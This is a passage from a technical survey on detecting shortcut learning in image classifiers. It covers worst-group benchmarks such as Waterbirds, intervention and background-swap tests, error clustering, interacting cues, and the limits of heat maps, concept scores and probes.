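If the test images already include some on which the cue misleads, it may be enough to score those separately. The standard benchmark is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). Researchers report a classifier's accuracy on whichever of these four groups it handles worst. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was right on 93.6 percent of test images overall and 74.9 percent in its worst group. The overall figure could hide even complete failure on waterbirds on land, which make up only 1.2 percent of the training set.

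Newer general-purpose models also perform worse on some groups of images. Without further training, CLIP scored 60.0 percent on Waterbirds overall and 31.5 percent in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a recent model that answers questions about images, scored 86.5 percent overall and 70.6 percent in its worst group when the prompt told it to ignore the background, and considerably lower without that instruction. CLIP did far better on generated pictures of four dog breeds in various landscapes, often beating networks trained for the task. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that its training data contained a great many dogs.

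Waterbirds comes with its groups labelled, but Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied groups that nobody had recorded. A radiologist looked through the mistakes of a chest X-ray network, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The chance that the network scored a patient with a collapsed lung above one without was 0.87 overall, 0.94 if the patient with the collapsed lung had a drain, and 0.77 if not. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The overall figure was still high because 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

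This is strong evidence of a problem but weaker evidence of a shortcut. Collapsed lungs with drains may be easier to see for some other reason, which a tester could check by erasing the drains from the images. In another of the team's examples, a network found 98.1 percent of hip fractures overall but only 90.0 percent of subtle ones. That gap is a problem too, but subtle fractures are hard to see, and nothing in that result suggests a misleading cue.

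Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose that specialists list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This works for the subgroups they think of. Hospital records are of limited help in finding others because, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, they leave out properties of the image signal that can cause errors. The records will include a patient's age, but probably not how the scanner's software sharpened the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the groups on which medical systems fail do not always match the information that developers have.

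### Changing one cue

An intervention test changes a suspected cue, keeps the rest of the image fixed and records how the answer changes. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the change with the score that the network gives a label before converting its scores to probabilities. If *x* is the original image, *x*′ the same image without the cue, and *z*(·) the score for the label the network gave the original, the effect of the cue is

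Δ = *z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*′)

If a network scores "waterbird" at 7 with a lake behind the bird and at 4 with a neutral background, the difference, Δ, is 3. The network relied on the lake even if it predicts "waterbird" in both cases.

The tester can mask the cue, swap it for another or add it where it was absent. To test the watermark, Li and colleagues added a similar one across the middle of every picture in ImageNet's test set, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. The average fall across all the models they tested was 10.7 points. Some of this loss must occur because the watermark covers part of the object. The average probability that ResNet-50 assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, too little to account for its 26.7-point loss in accuracy.

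Better evidence is that the watermark raised accuracy on cartons while lowering it on the other labels. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, and that of three versions of CLIP rose by 12 to 16. This is hard to explain if the watermark only obscured the images, because it would then have made cartons harder to recognise too.

Making such edits by hand is slow. Roder and Schweighofer automated background swapping, mainly to produce better training images, but the same composites could also be used as a test. People mark the squares that contain the bird on a 16-by-16 grid over each of 287 Waterbirds pictures. A small network learns from these to find the bird in all the other pictures. The program then cuts out the bird, fills the hole in the background with an image generator, and pastes the bird onto a background from another picture. The tester must suspect that the classifier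 relies on the background and be able to say what counts as foreground, but doesn't need a record of which background each picture has.

In the hardest version of Waterbirds tested, the training pictures included no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.4 percent with ordinary training and 92.2 percent with training on the swapped pictures. On generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four kinds of scenery, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5 to 87.2 percent. The program also resized, moved and rotated the objects, but those changes are unlikely to explain gains this large. How well the gap left by each object was filled mattered little, and even scrambled pixels worked almost as well as the image generator. How cleanly the object was cut out mattered more, and accuracy fell sharply when the labels marked only the squares entirely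 within the bird, which left pieces of it in the background.

### When the edit is at fault

Pasted objects can also end up in implausible places, as Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge, and a network might misclassify a floating truck even if it never relied on the road to recognise trucks. The best control is an edit of the same kind that leaves the suspected cue unchanged. Xiao's team pasted objects onto other backgrounds from the same class and found that most of the fall in accuracy came from the pasting.

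*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a program that edits suspected cues and accepts one as a shortcut if the edit changes the network's scores more than a harmless edit does. The results depended greatly on the choice of harmless edit. When the program used simple pixel changes for comparison, it wrongly accepted 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one water background for another. When it compared each edit with a placebo of the same kind, it accepted none of them. Alavi chose this comparison after noticing the problem, so the result needs to be repeated on new data.

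Testers also have to discard failed edits. Wang and Lu drop image pairs in which the cue remains, something else has changed or the editing is obvious. This is sensible, but Alavi points out that if the filtering tends to reject good edits that change the network's answer, the network will look more reliable than it is. Someone should therefore inspect a random sample of the accepted pairs and, ideally, of the rejected ones.

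### Retraining with more or less of a cue

Age can be a legitimate clue in a chest X-ray, since many diseases become more common with it, but nobody can edit it out of the image. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, therefore changed the network instead of the images. They gave it two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, both computed from the same internal features. During training, they varied how much the age output influenced those features. A positive setting made the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings.

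They then measured two things in each network. To find out how much information about age it encoded, they froze its features and trained a simple predictor of age on them. The predictor's average error should fall between 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, and 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age every time. The second measurement was how steeply the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age. A steepness *s* of 0.02 means a change of about 22 percent per decade of age, since e^(0.02 × 10) ≈ 1.22. If networks that encode less information about age also treat patients of different ages more equally, the use of age is probably causing some of the inequality.

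Brown and colleagues checked the method by removing some training images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and disease. The correlations below are between the error in predicting age and the inequality, so a negative value indicates a shortcut.

| Training data | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Original, sick patients 3 years older on average | −0.22 | Yes |
| Biased, 11 years older | −0.67 | Yes |
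| Balanced | 0.12 | No |

The experiment also shows why finding a cue inside a network does little to show that the network relies on it. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the difference was 1.6 percent per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47 percent for those trained on biased data.

In a skin classifier, accuracy on acne also varied strongly with age, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Here the correlation was −0.18 and not significant (*p* = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. That conclusion is weakly supported, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, and the two results fall on either side of a conventional significance threshold.

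The test requires a record of the attribute for every patient and the ability to retrain the network many times, so a hospital that buys a finished product cannot run it. It shows whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut, but does not measure how much a particular finished network relies on it. Networks trained the same way can differ, as D'Amour's 50 copies of ResNet-50 showed.

### Searching for failing groups

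A good result on any test of a named cue confirms only that the network avoids shortcuts somebody already knew about, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes. Several programs therefore search a network's errors for groups of similar images without anyone naming a cue in advance.

Domino, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), first uses a network such as CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It then clusters the images using these lists, the true labels and the classifier's answers, so that each cluster tends to contain one kind of mistake. Because CLIP also turns text into such lists, Domino can look for the phrase closest to each cluster, such as "a photo of the sky".

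To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a planted group of examples on which a model did badly. Domino recovered the group in 36 percent of the cases, and earlier methods recovered it in at most 23 percent. In some cases, the model did badly because the group was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels, rather than because of a shortcut.

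Simple clustering has exposed at least one real shortcut, a network's reliance on chest drains to recognize collapsed lungs. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. Only 17 percent of the images in the cluster with the most errors had drains, compared with 84 percent in the cluster with the fewest. The same method failed on X-rays of bones, where the high-error and low-error clusters contained almost equal shares of the subgroups the researchers knew about.

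In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) report better results with networks that first predict a list of named properties and then predict the label from them. For each planted group, they took the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster and counted how many belonged to the group. On Waterbirds, about 80 percent did with their method, compared with 62 to 72 percent with Domino on the same networks. But the list of properties included the background, so the method picked the right cue from a list that people had supplied, which is easier than discovering one that nobody had named.

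A buyer without access to a network's internals can still search for shortcuts. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method that uses only the classifier's output probabilities, and it produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. These successes may not carry over to harder cases, because most of the benchmarks use simplified shortcuts like the one in Waterbirds, as *GH-ESD* (2025) notes. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted known weaknesses in artificial images and found that how well these were recovered depended on how many there were and on the features that defined them.

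This approach misses some shortcuts. It needs errors to cluster, so it would have found nothing in the original tank photographs, where the weather always matched the label. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* also argues that training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so clusters based on their internal features may miss differences between scanners. That objection applies less to shortcuts, because if a network relies on a scanner's trace, its internal features must contain some sign of it.

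Search and intervention work best together, because search finds possible shortcuts for intervention to test. Alavi's program does this automatically. It compares captions of pictures the network got wrong with captions of pictures it got confidently right, uses the differences to propose possible shortcuts, and tests each one by editing pictures. It named the planted shortcuts in four of five datasets under a lenient scoring rule fixed in advance, and in two under a strict one. Editing was the weak point, since only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. The method can also propose only cues that a caption mentions, so it would miss a faint sensor trace.

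### Cues that act together

Suppose a vehicle classifier might respond to ten cues besides the vehicle, each with two possible values, such as snow or no snow and high or low sun. These cues can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A tester who starts from an ordinary image, with no snow and a high sun, and changes one cue at a time tests eleven combinations, including the original. If the classifier fails only when snow and a low sun occur together, it passes all eleven tests but fails in 256 of the 1,024 combinations, or a quarter.

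Trying all 1,024 combinations of the ten cues is possible if a computer makes the images, but twenty cues would have more than a million combinations. Testing pairs takes far fewer images. Six versions of an image are enough to include every combination of values for every pair of the ten cues. The first version leaves all the cues unchanged, and each cue changes in a different set of three of the other five versions. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each cue, and any two of them overlap, so any two cues change together in at least one version. This test catches any pair of cue values that causes failure regardless of the other cues, but the tester still has to find out which pair was responsible and may miss a failure that needs three cues.

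Joint effects of shortcuts are common enough to matter. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of pictures that each show a car in a town or country scene beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier has to tell urban types of car from country types. The scene matches the car in 95 percent of the training pictures, and the object independently matches it in 95 percent, so both mislead in only 0.25 percent. The table shows how many points of accuracy the networks lost compared with their accuracy on the usual mix of pictures.

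| Training | Scene misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Corrected for the scene | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Corrected for the object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Corrected for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With ordinary training, the two cues together did far more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The corrected networks were trained with a method that gives extra weight to whichever group is doing worst. When the researchers gave this method information about only one of the cues, the network did worse when the other cue was misleading. Li and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

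In Alavi's explanation, the second shortcut need not get stronger. In a simplified linear model, each cue adds a fixed number of votes for the label it suggests. Suppose the car's shape is worth 3 votes, the scene 2 and the object 2. If only the scene misleads, the right label wins by 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 votes. If both the scene and the object mislead, it loses by 1. If the network is then retrained to ignore the object, the margin when the scene misleads shrinks from 3 to 1, because the object no longer helps to outvote the scene. A car whose shape is harder to read, worth only 1 vote, was classified correctly by 1 vote before and is now misclassified by 1, although the scene still has 2 votes. Retraining still improves the worst case, in which both cues mislead, as it did in the table.

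The model predicts the behavior of real networks fairly well. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Training the network to ignore the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. Correcting one shortcut is therefore usually worthwhile, as long as the tester scores every group again. Many studies could not detect this kind of loss because they consider only one misleading cue at a time, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) does by design.

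The voting model also suggests that testing cues one at a time would work better if the tester recorded the network's scores as well as its answers. Alavi trained networks on pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, including a coloured border and a tint. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it, and a test that counted changed answers detected no cues in three of five networks. A test that recorded the scores detected all eight. This test relies on each cue shifting the score by itself, so it would still miss a pair of cues that affect the score only in combination.

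Li and colleagues propose correcting for several shortcuts at once. They train several copies of the network's last layer, each on pictures with one kind of edit, and another small classifier weights the copies for each picture. On UrbanCars, this cut the accuracy losses to 2.1 points when the scene was misleading, 2.7 when the object was and 5.9 when both were. The engineer has to name every type of shortcut beforehand, and accuracy can suffer if some are left out. When Alavi corrected for four of the eight cues in the cat and dog pictures, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on images where only the remaining cues were misleading.

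## Heat maps and concept scores as detectors of shortcuts

An intervention test can change only a cue that somebody already suspects. Engineers therefore also use explanation methods, which calculate what a trained network's answers depended on. An attribution map scores the parts of an image by how much they influenced the answer, while a concept score measures the influence of a property that a person has named, such as stripes.

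### Computing an attribution map

An attribution map, or heat map, colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's answer. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several other names for it, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map. The simplest version uses derivatives. To explain the answer "horse" for a picture *x*, a program takes *h*(*x*), the network's "horse" score before its conversion to a probability, and calculates, for the pixel in row *a* and column *b*,

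*M*(*a*, *b*) = |∂*h*(*x*)/∂*x*(*a*, *b*)|

Each pixel's value measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The program computes all the values in one backward pass through the network, similar to those used in training to adjust the connections, and shows the largest values in the brightest colours.

Derivatives describe small changes, so they can miss a cue that has a large effect. Suppose the "horse" score depends on the darkness *t* of a mark in the corner and equals *t* up to a limit of 1. If *t* is 2, making the mark slightly lighter doesn't change the score, so the derivative is 0 and the map shows nothing in that corner. Yet erasing the mark would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients, a variant, averages the derivative over a series of pictures that runs from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the total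 change in the pixel. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second, which gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full effect. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the derivatives over copies of the picture with random noise added.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME that works without access to the network's internals. It divides a picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out a random selection of them, and records the probability *f*(*z*) that the network gives the label for the altered picture *z*. After many repetitions, it looks for a weight for each patch that makes

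Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *w* · *z*′]²

as small as possible. Here *z*′ is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden one, *w* is the list of weights, and π(*z*) makes altered pictures count for more the closer they are to the original. LIME allows only a few patches to have weights, ten in the paper's image examples, and displays those that favour the label.

For a picture with two patches, an animal and some snow, the probability of "wolf" might be 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.2 with only the animal and 0.1 with neither. A constant of 0.1, plus 0.7 for the snow and 0.1 for the animal, fits all four results exactly, so the map would highlight the snow.

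LIME in effect runs an intervention test on every patch, and its unnatural masks cause the same problem as in the tests on spiders and tanks. It can also attribute a prediction only to patches, so it could not explain a classifier that labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tint, an example Ribeiro and colleagues mention.

### Computing a concept score

A heat map shows where in an image the evidence lies, but a person must work out what that evidence is. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start instead with a property that the tester chooses. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's answer "zebra", a tester collects pictures of striped things, perhaps 30 from a search engine, and a set of random pictures. The tester runs both sets through the network and records the activity of every unit in one layer, which gives a list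 of numbers for each picture. A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped pictures from the random ones using these lists. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, *v*, is the direction in which the layer's activity becomes more "striped".

The next step is to measure whether a small move in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. For a picture *x* with layer activity *f*(*x*), the sensitivity is

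*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

where ∇*h* lists how fast the "zebra" score changes with each unit in the layer. The concept score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. It ignores the size of *S*, so a score of 1 can mean that stripes are decisive or that they help a little in every picture.

Even a set of unrelated pictures will produce some direction. Testers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In two widely used networks, Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines, as they should. Siberian huskies also mattered for dog sleds, so a network may recognise a sled partly by the dogs in front of it.

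### Snow, tags and bubbles

In the best-known success of a heat map, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Like the tank story, the experiment changed in the retelling. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 blog post that presents the bad training as a mistake.

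Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's maps for the same pictures, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The maps probably helped, but the two errors were conflict images, from which nearly half the students had already identified the possible cue. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without maps.

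*LIMEtree* (2020) questions how far LIME's explanation of the husky picture can be trusted. Hiding a patch of snow by filling it with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The criticism is fair, but this flaw would tend to make LIME understate the importance of snow. The classifier's answers on the 60 further photographs are separate evidence that it relied on the background.

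Another experiment in the same paper used a text classifier with a fault that nobody had planted. The classifier separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94.0 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it was using words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. Its accuracy was 57.3 percent on pages from religious and atheist websites. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6 percent, but higher on the websites, at 69.0 percent. Non-experts in machine learning, recruited online, were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, whereas choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse one.

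Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had deliberately put in the images. They compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They made heat maps by passing a label's score backwards through the classifier, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, so that the pixel scores added up to the original score. One classifier's maps for horses were brightest at the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small source tag, often described as a copyright mark. Many researchers had used the collection, but nobody had noticed the tags before.

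The classifier that relied on the tag was an older type that used statistics of small image patches. The other was a neural network, and its heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the difference by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

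The network had also learned a shortcut, using the padding at the edges of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the method of padding strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers missed this shortcut when they looked through the heat maps for all 20 labels, but a program that grouped similar maps found it. The same program sorted the older classifier's horse pictures into four kinds, according to whether the evidence was a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on an upright picture or a tag on a wide one.

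A heat map showed that Dietterich's insect classifier relied on bubbles in the alcohol, a fault that, as in the horse case, nobody was looking for. This is weaker evidence than the horse case, because Dietterich gives no figures and mentions no test with the bubbles removed. In all these image cases, the cue was in its own part of the picture, and a person who saw it highlighted could tell at once that it was unrelated to the label. Heat maps of radar images, which highlighted the clutter around the vehicles, also benefited from a cue in a separate place.

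The weather in the tank story would be harder to detect with a heat map, because brightness is everywhere in a picture. Branwen expects a map to be useful even then, because an engineer who sees seemingly random pixels highlighted instead of the tank should wonder how the detector is finding tanks. Branwen also cites a 2017 demonstration in which covering the sky in a tank photograph did not affect a standard network, but covering the tracks did. However, that network was apparently sound, so the demonstration does not show how an engineer would interpret a faulty network's map.

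### A trial with planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods on networks in which they had deliberately created faults. The networks estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded knee arthritis, or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers created the faults by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one label.

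They identified the faulty networks with an intervention test. They added the signal to pictures that the network had not assigned to the label associated with that signal, then measured how often the network switched to that label. They counted a network as faulty if it switched more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and label.

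Three measures rate the visual similarity of the heat maps, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The measure for known signals compares a faulty network's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. The measure for unknown signals compares the maps of faulty and sound networks on pictures without the signal. If the maps look alike, a user who has only such pictures will get no warning. The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on pictures that contain the signal, where similar maps would make a sound network look faulty. The table gives the averages for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

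| Measure | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal (low is good) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well in networks that relied on it, but they hardly showed the blur. This counts against Branwen's hope for cues spread over a picture, at least for these methods. The maps also gave false alarms, which are just as serious. The similarity between a sound network's map of a tagged hand and the ideal map of a network that relied on the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, depending on the method. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore a reason to remove the tag and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

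The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. For the plain gradient, the similarity of 0.37 is weak on the researchers' own scale, so faulty and sound networks should have produced visibly different maps. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps would not alert a user. They may be right, because two sound networks with different random starting values could also produce different maps, and a user would need to know how much such maps normally differ before treating a strange one as a warning.

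This measure is also stricter than an ordinary audit because it assumes that the user has no pictures containing the signal. A user who doesn't know the signal may still have hundreds of pictures containing it. Dietterich and Lapuschkin's team, for example, both examined pictures from the same collections as the training data, which contained many bubbles and tags.

Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those, but did not reveal the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When the list of concepts contained only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers also tried ranking training pictures by their influence on an answer. This approach too depended on the user choosing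 a picture that contained the signal and noticing that the most influential training pictures also contained it.

In the last part of the trial, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group that the classifiers might rely on spurious signals and gave the other no hint. The table shows the median ratings.

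| Explanation shown | Sound, no hint | Faulty, no hint | Sound, with hint | Faulty, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, no method led participants to reject the faulty classifier conclusively. Heat maps and concept scores raised some doubt, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With a hint, participants rejected it only when they saw concept scores and the signal was visible. The ratings seem noisy, since participants with a hint but no explanation rated the faulty classifier above the sound one.

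The concept score can't be separated from the hint, because somebody must have thought of the tag before collecting pictures of it. The trial is therefore good evidence that concept scores can confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that heat maps cannot raise a suspicion, because they did so for the insects and the horses. But those are reported successes, and nobody knows how many engineers have looked at a faulty network's maps and noticed nothing.

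### A program that reads the maps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that the explanations contain more information than the trial suggested. They first criticise the trial's measures. When they applied the measure for unknown signals to artificial heat maps, it gave nearly the same score to maps designed to imitate an ideal explanation method (0.991) and maps of pure noise (0.996).

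They replaced the human reader with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. For each of three signals (a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of new pictures from the remaining 60 networks. Random guessing would be right half the time.

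With heat maps, the second classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time for networks trained on simple flat shapes, and 99 to 100 percent of the time for those trained on pictures of three-dimensional shapes. With influential training pictures, it was right 80 to 89 percent of the time for flat shapes and 68 to 87 percent for three-dimensional ones. It did worst with a method that reads named properties from the network's layers, at 71 to 74 percent for flat shapes and 57 to 72 percent for three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it could detect the shortcut from heat maps even when the picture lacked the signal and belonged to a label that had never gone with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person might have noticed.

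The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Adebayo's participants had to decide whether to recommend a classifier by looking at its explanations. Cardozo's second classifier learned from 140 networks, each labelled as trained with or without the same planted signal, so the signal was unknown only in that nobody pointed it out on the map. An engineer who has trained one network has no such collection. Cardozo's pictures were also far simpler than X-rays.

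It might still be possible to build a practical detector by training many networks with many different planted shortcuts and teaching a program to recognise the traces the shortcuts leave in heat maps. The program could itself learn a shortcut, so it would have to work for shortcuts unlike any in its training. Cardozo and colleagues did not test this, because they trained and tested their program on the same signal each time.

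### Properties that a network encodes but does not use

Concept scores start with a probe, which can predict a concept accurately even when the network ignores it, a weakness that the 2022 trial did not expose. A probe is a simple classifier, like the one that predicted age from the features of Brown's chest X-ray networks, some of which encoded age but hardly used it. Suppose half of an auditor's skin pictures show melanoma, and the dark edge of a microscope lens appears in 90 percent of these but only 10 percent of the others. If a network recognises melanoma perfectly and ignores the lens, a probe can still predict the lens with 90 percent accuracy by predicting it whenever the network's features indicate melanoma.

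*ICON decomposition* (2026) therefore considers all the listed concepts together, along with the correct label. It treats a layer's activity as a quantity that varies from picture to picture and divides this variance among them. First, it finds the combination of concepts and the combination of units that vary together most strongly, subtracts both, and repeats the search on what is left until another pair would add less than 1 percent. Then it credits the variance in each combination of units to the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets credit only for what the earlier ones have not explained. Whatever remains at the end is the unexplained share, so that

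share of concept 1 + … + share of concept *q* + share of the label + unexplained share = 1

Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 60 percent of the variance in some combination of units, the lens alone explains 45 percent, and the two together explain 61 percent. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, it gets 60 percentage points, the lens gets 1, and 39 remain unexplained. The lens would have looked important if considered alone. If the lens had the larger weight, it would get 45 points and the diagnosis would get 16.

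The researchers tried this on the ISIC 2019 skin pictures. They made ten versions of the dataset, pasting an artificial microscope edge onto between 0 and 90 percent of the melanoma pictures, and trained a network on each. As more melanoma pictures had the edge, its share of the total importance assigned to the listed artifacts and diagnoses rose from about 0 to 43 percent in the layer that gives the final scores.

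The more revealing test used the network that had never seen the microscope edge in training, so the correct score for the edge was always zero. The researchers audited this network with nine sets of pictures in which the correlation between the edge and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the edge was below 1 percent in the last two layers, while a linear probe's score rose with the correlation, reaching 12 percent. The researchers repeated the test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training, using a network that did rely on the microscope edge. ICON's score again stayed below 1 percent, while the score from one version of the concept direction varied between 0.5 and 11 percent from set to set.

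Comparing layers also helped distinguish a clean network from one that relied on the microscope edge. The edge was present in the early layers of both, as expected of something visible in the picture, so a tester who probed only an early layer would have found it in either network. It disappeared about four layers before the end of the clean network but lasted to the final scores in the other.

These artifacts were artificial, but the same paper also studied real brain scans. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. ICON attributed the network's final score mainly to sex, while a probe also pointed to the diagnosis and several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, which supports ICON's attribution.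 In a network that estimates age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status first among the concepts other than age. ICON attributed almost none of the network's estimate to employment, and a statistical test found no significant link between the two after accounting for age and other concepts.

ICON can assess only the concepts on the auditor's list, and it needs labels for each of them, usually for a few hundred pictures. The share of variance it leaves unexplained is a partial check for missing concepts. In the age network, about 22 percent of the variance in the final estimate matched none of the 30 concepts or the person's age. This could mean that a concept is missing or that the network encodes one in a way that a linear method cannot capture. ICON cannot distinguish these cases or identify a missing concept. Its estimates also contain errors, which in simulations with a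 known answer measured 0.22 in the second-last layer on a scale from 0 to 1, although the best rival method's error was 0.39.

The rule for shared variance also requires pictures in which one concept appears without the other, so it could not have separated the weather from the tanks in the original photographs.

### Training a network to have better heat maps

If a map shows that a network is using the background, an engineer might penalise the network during training whenever its map highlights anything outside the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this changes what the network uses or only what the map looks like. The researchers put small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually went with the label, or a tint over the whole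 picture. They tested the networks on pictures in which the shortcut was random.

One training method penalised any attribution outside the garment, and another rewarded maps that matched the garment's outline. These two methods raised the share of attribution that fell on the garment by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the test pictures by at most 1.6 points. A third method used the same outlines to cut out the garment and trained the network on it without its surroundings. It improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on these same test pictures, so the gains are more likely to be too high than too low.

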